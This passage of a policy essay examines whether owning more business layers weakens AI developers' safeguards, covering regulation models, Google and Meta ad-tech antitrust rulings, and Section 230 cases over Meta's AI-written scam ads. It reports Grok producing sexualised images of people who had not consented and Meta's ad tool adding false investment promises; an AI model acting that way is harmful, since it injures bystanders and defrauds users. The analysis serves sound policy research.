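Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a simpler market with one developer of a general-purpose model and one specialist that adapts it. The two companies first agree on how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer.

In a simple version, the developer brings safety to a level x, which costs it x². The specialist raises it to y, which costs it (y − x)². A safer product earns more, so revenue equals y. If they share revenue equally:

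developer's profit = y/2 − x²

specialist's profit = y/2 − (y − x)²

Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety the developer provides. The developer does best by providing 0.25, so the finished product reaches 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer can then invest nothing in safety, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. The specialist complies because it can still make a tiny profit. Safety falls slightly, and the developer's profit rises by about 30%.

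| Minimum safety required | Developer's level (x) | Finished product (y) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 from the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 from the developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no rule would, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share, some weak rule on the specialist makes the product less safe.

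Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more. They would have liked to agree to this without a regulator, but each would have been tempted to invest less than it had promised, and the rules make those promises credible.

The same formulas imply that a single owner would choose the last row even without rules, because its total profit, y − x² − (y − x)², is highest when x is 0.5 and y is 1. A weak rule also couldn't backfire, because the owner would have no other company to leave the work to. This is the strongest case for the internalization argument. Integration doubles safety here, whereas common ownership nearly halved it in the example based on Tsoy's model. The results differ mainly because this market has no competing specialists.

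A weak rule doesn't backfire in Tsoy's model. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using simple cost formulas and not modeling competition and bargaining in detail. How the downstream firms respond is also important. Laufer's specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer does, so a developer that cuts back gets a less safe product and less revenue, unless a rule forces the specialist to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's firms make it up anyway, so a minimum below their target changes nothing. The timing of the bargaining matters too, because Tsoy's provider negotiates after training the model and would get a lower fee for a less safe one, whereas Laufer's developer has already secured its share of the revenue.

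### Safety that nobody in the business pays for

Both models assume that safety is profitable. In Laufer's model, a safer product earns more revenue, and in Tsoy's, firms lose money when their chatbots cause accidents. These assumptions are sensible for a travel agency, whose customers don't want bad advice.

These models don't suit fraud or sexual images made without consent. The customer of a nudify app wants what a safeguard would prevent, and the woman in the photograph isn't a customer. If safety earned no revenue in Laufer's model, the developer and the specialist would both invest nothing in it, and so would a company that owned both. The same happens in Tsoy's model if accidents cost the firms nothing. A single owner takes account of the costs its businesses impose on each other, but it has no more reason than separate companies to take account of harm to strangers.

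Tsoy adds uncompensated harm to consumers in an appendix, but only to calculate what would be best for society, so the harm doesn't affect what the companies choose. The earlier result from Hua and Spier, that a platform facing no liability doesn't screen, also holds when the victims are bystanders.

The argument that owning more layers strengthens safeguards depends on harm from misuse costing the company money. Courts, regulators, advertisers or the company's own customers have to impose that cost, and it has to be weighed against the extra revenue from the added layer.

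### When ownership adds more exposure than revenue

Suppose a developer is considering a safeguard that costs $2 million and would stop one million misuses of its model, or $2 per misuse. Each misuse earns the model business $1 and the layer, perhaps an ad auction, $4. (These figures are invented too.)

A separate developer that adopts the safeguard gives up $1 of revenue per misuse and spends $2 on prevention, so it will adopt the safeguard if its exposure is more than $3 per misuse. A developer that also owns the layer gives up another $4, so it will adopt the safeguard only if its exposure is more than $7.

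The integrated developer isn't necessarily laxer, because owning the layer may increase its exposure as well.

| Exposure per misuse without the layer | Extra exposure from owning the layer | Separate developer | Integrated developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $1 | Adopts the safeguard | Doesn't |
| $2 | $6 | Doesn't | Adopts the safeguard |
| $4 | $5 | Adopts the safeguard | Adopts the safeguard |
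| $2 | $1 | Doesn't | Doesn't |

Owning more layers weakens enforcement only if it adds less exposure than revenue, which in this example means less than $4 of added exposure per misuse. Even then it may make no difference, as in the last row of the table, where neither developer has enough reason to act.

The second row illustrates the internalization argument in dollars. A misuse costs the two businesses $8 in total, but the model business bears only $2 of it. An integrated developer has to account for the other $6, which a separate developer ignores.

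The $4 should be the layer's loss net of any replacement revenue. If honest advertisers replaced five sixths of the lost revenue, as they did in the earlier auction with the fake investment fund, the loss would be about 67 cents. The integrated developer would then need an exposure of only $3.67, so ownership would matter much less.

If a company's chatbot refuses to write a scam ad, the fraudster may use another chatbot and still run the ad on the first company's platform. The platform then loses no revenue, so the company has less reason to resist the safeguard. But the company also gains less from it, because its platform still carries the scam and is exposed to the consequences.

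Meta's internal figures allow a rough comparison of this kind for an ad business. Its staff expected at most $1 billion in penalties, far less than the $7 billion a year from higher-risk scam ads. But Meta also estimated that it could have to pay as much as $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for its users' scam losses, according to the Reuters series on the Pulitzer Prizes website. The $9.3 billion covers only part of the world, Reuters doesn't give the period, and the $7 billion takes no account of honest advertisers who would replace the scammers. Still, a change in the law might plausibly take the same company, with the same layers, from too little exposure to more than enough.

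### Google and Meta

Google and Meta are the most obvious pair to compare, since both develop AI and sell huge amounts of advertising. Meta's own review concluded that it was harder to advertise scams on Google, but gave no reasons. The review drew on online discussions among fraudsters, who are well placed to know but may also talk most about the platform they use most.

Google and Meta differ in the share of advertisers whose identities they verify. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and in 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta's documents show that verified advertisers supplied 55% of its ad revenue in 2024. The percentages are not directly comparable because Meta's is a share of revenue. Large advertisers spend more and are more likely to be verified, so the share of Meta's advertisers that were verified was probably below 55%.

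The comparison counts against any claim that owning an ad business makes a developer as lax as Meta. It doesn't test premise 4, because Google might be even stricter if it sold no ads. It also doesn't control for the kind of advertising. Many of Google's ads appear in response to a search, while Meta's appear in a feed to people who weren't looking for anything, and feed ads may work better for a fake investment fund. Google may also have better technology, different customers or managers who care more about fraud.

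Figures on losses are even harder to interpret. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payments-related scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. But Meta's platforms are very large, and much of the fraud on them doesn't involve ads. Meta's staff estimated that users saw 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, such as fake classified listings and dating profiles, compared with 15 billion scam ads. A rival without an ad business would face the unpaid scams too.

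### Grok and its competitors

In January 2026, after X had announced its restrictions on Grok, nine Reuters reporters gave several chatbots photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often saying that the person in the picture had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests (82%). In 17 of those cases, the reporters had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. Later that month, it complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). Reuters couldn't tell whether the drop came from a change to Grok or from chance.

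OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all the identical or nearly identical requests that the reporters sent them. Google and Meta owned at least as many layers as Musk's companies did, and Meta, like Musk, controlled both a model and large social platforms. OpenAI sold subscriptions at the time but had not yet started showing ads. Gemini and Llama did as well as ChatGPT on this test, though one would expect them to do worse if owning more layers generally weakened refusals.

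This is better evidence than the comparison of Google and Meta because the reporters sent much the same requests to every company. But it covers only four developers and one kind of misuse. Grok's developer also differed from the others in ways unrelated to owning layers, such as its tiny safety team. And because three of the chatbots refused everything, the test can't detect smaller differences between them. It would have been more informative with harder requests that some of the three granted.

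In two different tests, Meta's general model refused to undress a colleague, while its ad-writing tool added false promises to Horwitz's investment ad. Both tools have the same owner, with much the same engineers to call on, but Meta was strict where little revenue was at stake and lax where it sells ads. This fits a more limited version of premise 4, in which a layer weakens only the safeguards that threaten its own revenue. It also fits a more mundane explanation, that a request to humiliate somebody who hasn't consented is much easier to recognize than a bad investment.

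### Small firms that own no other layer

Many nudify tools appear to come from small companies with no advertising system, app store or cloud business. Together, 85 nudify websites are estimated to make up to $36 million a year, an average of up to about $420,000 each. These companies have no other business to protect, yet they have hardly any safeguards against making fake nude images of strangers, because that is the service they sell.

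Nudify companies show that a company doesn't need to own several layers to tolerate misuse, but they are a poor comparison for Google or OpenAI. A nudify company chose its business because it was willing to make such images, so its lack of safeguards isn't a result of how many layers it owns. It also has little money or reputation to lose. Hua and Spier cite earlier work by Shavell on companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. Such companies tend to take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. The relevant difference may therefore be wealth. A rich developer that sold only access to its model would have far more to lose than a nudify website, even though neither owned another layer.

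A merger or sale would provide a better test, since it could show the same developer with and without a layer. xAI's purchase of X didn't provide one, because Musk controlled both companies before and after. OpenAI's move into advertising in February 2026 is more promising. Researchers could send the same requests for scam ads to versions of ChatGPT from before and after the move, where the older versions are still available, and to versions of the ad-free Claude from the same periods. If ChatGPT had become more willing to help relative to Claude, that would support premise 4. Researchers would need to include many borderline requests and count how many honest advertisers each model turned away, because a model that has become better at recognizing honest requests will also refuse less often.

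## What antitrust cases show about conflicted companies

An American court and the European Commission have both examined Google's conduct when it represented buyers and sellers of advertising and also ran the market where they traded. Their findings are more reliable than leaked documents because Google could contest the evidence and present its own case. But the findings concern competitors and prices rather than fraud or sexual images. They can show whether a company that owned several layers of a market acted on a conflict of interest, but further argument is needed to conclude that such a conflict leads to lax safeguards.

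### Three tools between a newspaper and an advertiser

A newspaper's website uses a publisher ad server, which is software that decides which ad fills each slot. Google's is DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), which it acquired when it bought DoubleClick in 2008. Advertisers bid for the space through a buying tool, such as Google Ads or Google's DV360. The bids go to an ad exchange, which runs an auction and keeps a fee. Google owns the exchange AdX. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers on AdX pay roughly a fifth of their gross revenue for access to bids from Google Ads.

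A newspaper wants its ad server to accept the best offer from any exchange, and an advertiser wants its buying tool to find good space cheaply on any exchange. Google collected the exchange fee only when the sale took place on its own exchange, AdX. The Justice Department's complaint quotes a Google executive who saw the problem and compared the arrangement to Goldman or Citibank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

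Google favored its ad exchange, AdX, on both the selling and buying sides, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology* (2025). DFP gave AdX the value of the best competing bid in advance. Google Ads avoided competing exchanges and placed its bids mainly on AdX, even though advertisers might have found better value elsewhere.

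### How Last Look worked

From about 2014, websites tried to get around AdX, Google's exchange, with header bidding. Code on the page collected offers from several exchanges before the ad space was offered to AdX. But most publishers still used Google's DFP software to make the final choice, so AdX had access to the best offer and could bid slightly more, an advantage known as Last Look. Kirkwood (2026), in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*, quotes a description of how this let Google "displace trades by a penny".

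Suppose a rival exchange offers a newspaper $10 per thousand views, after its own fee. An advertiser on AdX would pay up to $15, and AdX keeps 20%. (All figures except the 20% are invented.) With Last Look, AdX can see the rival's offer, so it charges the advertiser $12.51, which leaves $10.01 for the newspaper. Without Last Look, the advertiser has to guess how much to bid. A bid of $14 beats the rival, but a bid of $12 leaves only $9.60 for the newspaper after the fee, and the rival wins.

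| | Advertiser on AdX pays | Google keeps | Newspaper receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Last Look | $12.51 | $2.50 | $10.01 |
| Without it, advertiser bids $14 | $14.00 | $2.80 | $11.20 |
| Without it, advertiser bids $12 | Nothing (rival wins) | Nothing | $10.00 |

If the two guesses are equally likely, Last Look raises Google's average income from the slot from $1.40 to $2.50 and costs the newspaper 59 cents. Google earns less per sale than it would from a $14 bid, but it makes the sale every time. The rival exchange gets only the space that no AdX advertiser wanted at $12.51, so its advertisers have a good reason to move to AdX.

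The newspaper could have fought back by demanding $12 from AdX and only $10 from everyone else. Google dropped Last Look in 2019 but that same year introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for its competitors. Kirkwood cites documents uncovered by the Justice Department that indicate Google meant the rule to undermine header bidding. These are closer to proof of motive than anything in the Meta documents, except possibly an employee's comment that "the revenue impact is too high".

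The amount each practice cost publishers is harder to determine. Google kept AdX's fee at about 20% for over a decade, which is difficult for an exchange to do when its customers can easily leave. But the fee reflects all of Google's practices, along with the real value of reaching its advertisers. The court didn't try to separate these effects. Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* explains that the court examined the combined effect of Google's strategy on competition.

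Publishers suing Google for damages have estimated part of the harm in dollars. Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026) reports that a class of about 5,000 large publishers can seek $1.7 billion, an average of $340,000 each. USA Today's owner can seek about $900 million and the Daily Mail's about $600 million. American antitrust law triples any damages a jury awards, so Google could owe up to about $9.6 billion. These are the claimants' own calculations, and a judge has so far decided only that juries may hear them.

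### The findings against Google

On April 17, 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in eastern Virginia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied the two together. Witnesses testified that publishers had to use Google's ad server, DFP, because only it gave them full access to Google's advertisers through its exchange, AdX. But Brinkema rejected the government's claim about tools for advertisers because the government had failed to prove that those tools formed a distinct market.

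The European Commission reached its decision that September. It drew the markets differently, and found that Google dominated the tools for advertisers as well:

| Tool | Google's product | American court | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher ad server | DFP | Illegal monopoly | Google abused its dominance |
| Ad exchange | AdX | Illegal monopoly | Gained from the abuse in the other two markets |
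| Advertiser's buying tool | Google Ads, DV360 | Claim about Google's ad network rejected | Google abused its dominance |

The Commission concluded that Google had intentionally given AdX an advantage since at least 2014, which strengthened AdX's ability to charge a high fee. It fined Google €2.95 billion (about $3.5 billion), an amount Google takes in from advertising in less than five days.

The Commission ordered Google to stop favoring AdX and, separately, to end its "inherent conflicts of interest". In the second order, the Commission treated a conflict of interest much as the National Academies committee treated doctors' conflicts, as a feature of the situation that remains even if the misconduct stops. The Commission's preliminary view was that Google would have to sell part of the business.

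Google replied, in a statement quoted by MLex, that the fine was unjustified and that "there's nothing anticompetitive in providing services for ad buyers and sellers". That's fair as a general point, since many brokers serve both sides of a deal. But both authorities condemned Google for using its position on one side to steer business to its own exchange, not simply for serving both sides.

### Remedies and appeals

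The Justice Department asked Judge Brinkema to make Google sell its ad exchange, AdX, and publish the code that its ad server for publishers, DFP, uses to pick the winning ad. If that didn't restore competition, Google would also have to sell the rest of DFP. She refused all three requests on September 2, 2026. In an opinion unsealed two weeks later, she called a breakup "neither realistic nor needed".

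In the critical account *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, Montoya (2026) explains why Brinkema declined to order a breakup. Brinkema thought that separating the systems would be too complex, that the government had no committed buyer, and that rules on Google's conduct could achieve the same result. She also noted that AI might disrupt advertising on the open web. The government had presented evidence that Google invented new tactics whenever it gave up old ones, but she held that courts don't order breakups to ensure that a monopolist has no incentive to break the law again.

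Instead, Google must connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, the main system for header bidding, and send live bids from AdX to competing ad servers. It must drop Unified Pricing Rules and must not bring back Last Look. Google Ads must not favor Google's own tools when bidding for the kind of ad space the case covers. These requirements last six years, and Montoya notes that they exempt DV360, which big advertisers use.

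Google volunteered some of these changes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) says that Google executives kept offering new pledges while testifying, and that the company made further concessions after the trial, including the commitment against discriminatory bidding. The department has an obvious reason to tell the story this way. Still, Google could have made the same changes years earlier, when publishers were asking for them. X and Apple also tightened their rules after regulators or prosecutors took an interest.

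Neither case is over. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department left open whether it would challenge the refusal to order a breakup. Google is appealing. In late October, publishers urged the New York court hearing the damages claims not to pause a scheduled trial, arguing that Google's appeal would not disrupt their cases, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

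Google also said it would appeal the European fine, according to DW. Wolters Kluwer's *Impact of the EC decision on Google’s AdTech* notes that an appeal doesn't suspend the order to stop favoring AdX. A year after the fine, the Commission had still not decided whether to force a sale, and Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026) describes Brinkema's ruling as a new obstacle to one. European law allows a forced sale only if no conduct rule would work equally well, or if an equally effective rule would burden the company more than a sale. However, EU officials have said that earlier fines and conduct rules let companies carry on in a different form, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

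### App stores, and Meta's victory over the FTC

Courts have disagreed about how much power app stores have. In 2023, a jury found that Google had an illegal monopoly over the distribution of Android apps. In 2021, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found no proof of a federal antitrust violation in Epic's case against Apple, though she did find that Apple broke California law by stopping developers from telling customers about other ways to pay. Law360's *Google Fined €890M By EU For Restricting Competition* reports that the EU's July 2026 fines against Google were partly for a similar practice, restricting developers from directing users to cheaper options. These cases establish that a store can limit its customers' alternatives, and its commission depends partly on those limits, but they don't establish that the store inspects apps less carefully as a result.

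Meta won the antitrust case that the FTC brought against it in 2020. The FTC had argued that Meta preserved a monopoly in social networking among friends and family by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. On November 18, 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta has such a monopoly now, regardless of whether it had one in the past. Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest on videos and other material from strangers, where Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg also considered what people did when an app became unavailable. For example, when TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025, many of its users turned to Facebook and Instagram.

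The FTC appealed in January 2026. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that, with the Google ruling, the American agencies have lost all three attempts to break up large technology companies. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

The Meta ruling counts against the idea that a lack of competition explains the company's scam ads. Meta's staff estimated that prohibited ads brought in 10% of revenue in 2024, when, according to Boasberg, the company was competing with TikTok and YouTube for users' time. But the case was about users, not advertisers, and a company can have some power over its customers without legally being a monopolist. A shop that can only reach its customers on Instagram may have little choice about where to advertise, even if there are many other video apps.

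### From prices to safeguards

The Google cases support a general point behind premise 3, that people in an integrated company will design its systems to increase its revenue at the expense of customers who rely on them. Publishers and advertisers are relatively well placed to resist because they can hire lawyers and economists, yet it took them years to find out how the auctions worked. Scam victims know even less about a platform's fraud filter. If Google was willing to shortchange newspapers, one might expect it to care even less about scam victims, who are strangers to it.

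Google favored AdX, but Meta's staff and consultants thought Google was stricter than Meta about scam ads. A company that acts on one conflict of interest evidently doesn't have to act on all of them. The incentives also differed, because Google collected a fee on every honest sale it steered to AdX, while a fraudulent ad can bring complaints and perhaps prosecution as well as revenue.

Market power is relevant to misuse if weak competition lets a company keep users and advertisers that misuse would otherwise drive away. The Google case partly supports this premise. A newspaper that found ads for a fake investment fund beside its articles would have had good reason to drop AdX, since readers might blame the newspaper. But by leaving, it would have lost access to many of Google's advertisers. Publishers stayed despite the 20% fee, so they would probably have stayed despite some scam ads. No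 court has examined whether they did, or whether Google took advantage of that.

The rest of the premise is weaker, because a company loses users over misuse only if they know about it and mind it enough to leave. Meta's users had alternatives and distrusted the company, but they kept logging in. More competition would not have changed that unless users could tell which platform was safer.

Market power also affects how much a company loses when it blocks an honest advertiser by mistake. An advertiser with alternatives may leave for good, while one without them will appeal and come back. The table applies the earlier threshold formula to an ad that brings in $1, using invented costs.

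| Who can easily switch to a competitor | Extra cost of blocking an honest advertiser (g) | Cost of running a fraud (L) | Block when the probability of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and advertisers | $4 | $6 | 50% |
| Advertisers only | $4 | $2 | 83% |
| Users only | $0 | $6 | 17% |
| Neither | $0 | $2 | 50% |

Power over users makes the company more lenient, because users stay after a bad experience, but power over advertisers makes it stricter, because offending them is less risky. With these numbers, a company with both kinds of power sets exactly the same threshold as one with neither. With other numbers, it could be more lenient or stricter, so a monopolist isn't necessarily lax.

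If Google's new obligations make publishers freer to leave AdX, researchers could sample the exchange's ads over the next few years and compare the share that are scams with the share on other exchanges. If the share fell only on AdX, that would suggest that market power had allowed lax enforcement.

### When competition makes a company laxer

Competition improves a product in the ways its customers want, and some customers want leniency. Car owners in New York, for instance, want their cars to pass the state's emissions test, and they, rather than the people who breathe the exhaust, choose which garage does the testing. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel studied about 28 million of these tests in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

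Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's, credit ratings from the two older agencies rose and became worse at predicting default. So adding a competitor can make a conflict of interest worse when the party being evaluated chooses its evaluator.

An advertising platform faces more mixed pressures than a garage, because fraudsters want it to be lenient while users and honest advertisers want it to be strict. In Madio and Quinn's model, fiercer competition for users still tends to make platforms more lenient. Nudify apps are more like the garage, because the customer wants the forbidden image and the person it harms has no say.

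Competition can also make it more expensive to ban a fraudster, by dividing honest advertisers among several platforms. In the earlier auction, banning the fake investment fund cost the platform only $5 per thousand views, because the bank's bid kept the price at $25. Now suppose that the bank has moved its advertising to a competing platform, and that the first platform won't sell the spot for less than $10. The fund still pays $30 to beat the shoe shop. If the platform bans the fund, the shoe shop pays only $10, so the ban costs $20 instead of $5. (A bank that advertises on both platforms would remove the problem.)

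A large company also bears more of the damage that fraud does to advertising in general. If one scam makes people slightly warier of all online ads and costs the industry $10, a company with 80% of the market loses $8, while a company with 10% loses $1 and its competitors lose the other $9. Leathern's warning that scams make every ad less effective should therefore worry Google or Meta more than a small ad network.

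Antitrust law can also make a powerful company hesitate to enforce its rules. Apple may have hesitated to remove Grok because xAI was already suing it. Google may face a similar problem under Brinkema's order. If it refuses to deal with an exchange that carries too many fraudulent ads, the exchange can complain of discrimination, and the official who monitors Google will have to decide whether the fraud was the real reason.

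## Legal responsibility for advertisements made with a platform's own AI

When a platform runs a fraudulent ad that somebody else wrote, American law usually protects the platform from lawsuits over the ad's content. The platform may lose that protection if its own AI wrote part of the ad. A company that owns both the writing tool and the ad auction could therefore face more legal risk than one that owns only the auction, and so have more reason to be strict about fraud. How much more risk it faces depends on a few recent court rulings, nearly all of them about Meta.

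### What Section 230 protects

Section 230, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*, defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. An ad can therefore have two providers. If Meta helped to create a scam ad, it can't use Section 230 as a defense for that ad, even though a scammer ordered and paid for it.

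Almost every platform helps advertisers a little, if only by cropping their pictures, so courts need a way to disregard trivial help. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, asks whether the platform contributed materially to what makes the content illegal, as the law professor Rebecca Tushnet explains in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*. Under that test, brightening the photograph in the ad for the invented investment fund wouldn't matter, but adding a false claim that the fund returned 40% last year would.

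### Two rulings on the same day

On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in northern California ruled on two lawsuits over pump-and-dump schemes. In these schemes, fraudsters acquire a cheap stock, persuade others to buy it, and sell their own shares before the price collapses.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* had clicked on Facebook and Instagram ads for investment groups that led to WhatsApp chats, where scammers persuaded them to buy nearly worthless shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. They alleged that the scammers had made the ads with three of Meta's tools, including Advantage+ creative. Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that Advantage+ would not have produced the false statements without the scammers' instructions, but that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

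In *Suddeth v. Meta*, investment advisers sued over ads in which scammers had used their names and photographs for fake endorsements. They argued that Meta had helped develop the ads by finding the users most likely to respond. Seeborg dismissed the case because the scammers alone had chosen to impersonate the advisers, and he considered Meta's targeting tools "content neutral on their own".

| Meta's system | What it does with an ad | Ruling of March 24, 2026 |
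|---|---|---|
| Targeting (Suddeth) | Chooses who sees it | Section 230 protects Meta |
| Flexible Format (Bouck) | Chooses the layout and which of the advertiser's images to show | May count as helping to create the ad |
| Dynamic Creative (Bouck) | Combines the advertiser's text, images and videos in new ways | May count as helping to create the ad |
| Advantage+ creative (Bouck) | Generates new text and images | May count as helping to create the ad, and is the strongest of the three claims |

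Seeborg relied on *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 decision by Judge P. Casey Pitts of the same court. Scammers had impersonated a prominent businessman to sell sham cryptocurrency investments. The businessman alleged that Meta's software mixed and matched the advertisers' material and used generative AI to produce the versions that users were most likely to click on. Pitts found a genuine factual dispute about Meta's role in creating the ads and let the case continue.

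Forrest and the advisers in Suddeth made much the same complaint, that Meta had profited while scammers used their faces. They got different results largely because Forrest's lawyers described how Meta's tools assembled the ads, while the advisers' lawyers focused on how Meta spread them. Plaintiffs' lawyers will presumably mention the AI tools in future cases.

The Bouck ruling didn't establish that Meta's AI wrote any of the ads. At that stage a judge must assume the complaint is true and decide whether the plaintiffs deserve a chance to prove it. The plaintiffs pointed to at least 86 versions of an ad featuring Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist, but scammers could have made those by hand or with another company's chatbot. Seeborg also cited Horwitz's test of Advantage+, which is good evidence that the tool can add false claims to an ad, but not that it did so for these scammers.

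In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests a broader reading of Bouck, under which Section 230 has limited application to anything new that a generative model produces. On that reading, Section 230 would give xAI little protection for Grok's images of real people, because Grok produced them, even though users supplied the photographs and requests.

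### Whether a company knows what its software has reviewed

Section 230 is only a defense, so the Bouck plaintiffs still needed a valid claim. Their main claim was that Meta had aided and abetted fraud. In California, aiding and abetting requires substantial assistance and actual knowledge of the particular wrong, so knowing that fraud is common on one's platform isn't enough.

The plaintiffs argued that Meta had learned of the fraud when it reviewed the ads. Seeborg accepted that passing a routine review doesn't normally prove knowledge, but he thought these ads "facially ridiculous". In one, Subramanian appeared to offer free trading lessons with daily returns of 30 to 40%, on behalf of "AI Investment" rather than her employer. Meta replied that it relied heavily on software for its reviews. Seeborg called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software and couldn't then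 claim ignorance of what passed through it.

Goldman objects that the judge got into the question of when a machine "knows" something and treated it superficially. The judge may instead have regarded handing the job to software as willful blindness. Goldman thinks this too needed a proper argument, since companies now use software to screen many things without a person looking.

Tushnet makes the more practical criticism that nobody at Meta had specific knowledge of the ads, so the ruling penalizes the company for having an automated review instead of none. She also notes that fraud victims usually have to show they reasonably relied on what they were told, which is hard for the plaintiffs if the ads were ridiculous at a glance.

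Holding platforms liable for what they learn by reviewing ads would reward them for not reviewing ads. But giving up ad review wouldn't have been enough to protect Meta from liability here. Seeborg held that Meta might also have acquired knowledge earlier, when a scammer asked Advantage+ for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits. A company could avoid that kind of knowledge only by giving up the writing tool.

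Meta's penalty bids might be better evidence of knowledge than an ad's appearance, because they apply only to advertisers its systems already suspect. A score of 80% is still a suspicion, and a court might well decide that suspicion isn't actual knowledge. But the score concerns a particular advertiser, and Meta raised that advertiser's price because of it, so the company could hardly argue that its software's conclusions never affected its business.

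### How securities law ended the case

On June 11, 2026, Seeborg dismissed Bouck, eleven weeks after letting it continue. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA) blocks most large state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying or selling nationally traded securities. Congress wanted such cases to follow the stricter federal rules.

The plaintiffs had escaped Section 230 by arguing that some of the false statements were Meta's own. But SLUSA bars claims that Meta's false statements led people to buy shares. The plaintiffs answered that the statements had been material only to their joining the groups, not to their decision to buy. Seeborg replied that they were trying "to have it both ways", because SLUSA blocked the case if the statements were material to the purchases, and Meta hadn't contributed to the loss if they weren't. Law360's *Meta Beats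 Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* also attributes the dismissal to the judge's earlier ruling.

Two similar cases, *Daigneau v. Meta* and *Irving v. Meta*, failed on July 17. The plaintiffs had bought shares in Ostin Technology and Jayud Global Logistics after seeing ads on Facebook and Instagram. Another judge on the same court agreed with Seeborg that SLUSA blocks claims over Meta's role in creating, optimizing and targeting such ads.

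These dismissals leave Seeborg's reading of Section 230 intact, though other judges don't have to follow it. They also matter less to most scam victims than to these plaintiffs. SLUSA wouldn't normally apply to an ad for a fake medicine, or to the invented investment fund, whose shares don't exist and so aren't traded. SLUSA also doesn't stop one person from suing alone, but it wouldn't make sense for someone who has lost $2,000 to hire a lawyer to fight Meta, and class actions exist largely for people in that position.

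Investors could instead sue under Rule 10b-5, the federal securities rule against fraud. The Supreme Court has held that the "maker" of a false statement under the rule is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. The law professor Seth Oranburg argues in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026) that a platform whose AI controls the finished ad might be its maker, a question no court had yet considered. Goldman doubts that the Bouck plaintiffs would try this because federal securities claims are hard to plead.

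Meta could reasonably object to Oranburg's theory on the grounds that advertisers can refuse the variants Advantage+ suggests, as Horwitz did, and so keep the final say over the content. This objection is weaker when an advertiser approves all the variants in bulk and Meta's software then decides which one each person sees.

### Whether terms of service bind the platform

People who lose money to scam ads have also sued Meta for breaking its terms of service. These contract claims don't depend on who wrote the ad. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit revived Facebook users' contract claims but held that Section 230 blocked their other claims.

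Under its terms, Meta will "take appropriate action" if it learns of harmful conduct. In September 2025 Judge Jeffrey White ruled that this could be a binding promise, and that Meta may have broken it if, as the users allege, it courted scam advertisers and let them return after bans. He also refused to enforce the terms that limit Meta's liability. According to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*, he found the disclaimer for third-party ads "unconscionable". In Bouck, by contrast, Seeborg read Meta's terms as obliging users not to post scams but as stating only aspirations for Meta itself.

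Goldman sides with Meta in *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*. The statement in Facebook's terms may only reserve Meta's right to act, and it doesn't settle who decides what is appropriate. Facebook did remove the seller of the car kit, but the seller came back under another name. Since every self-service ad system lets some scams through, Goldman fears Facebook could end up liable for all of them.

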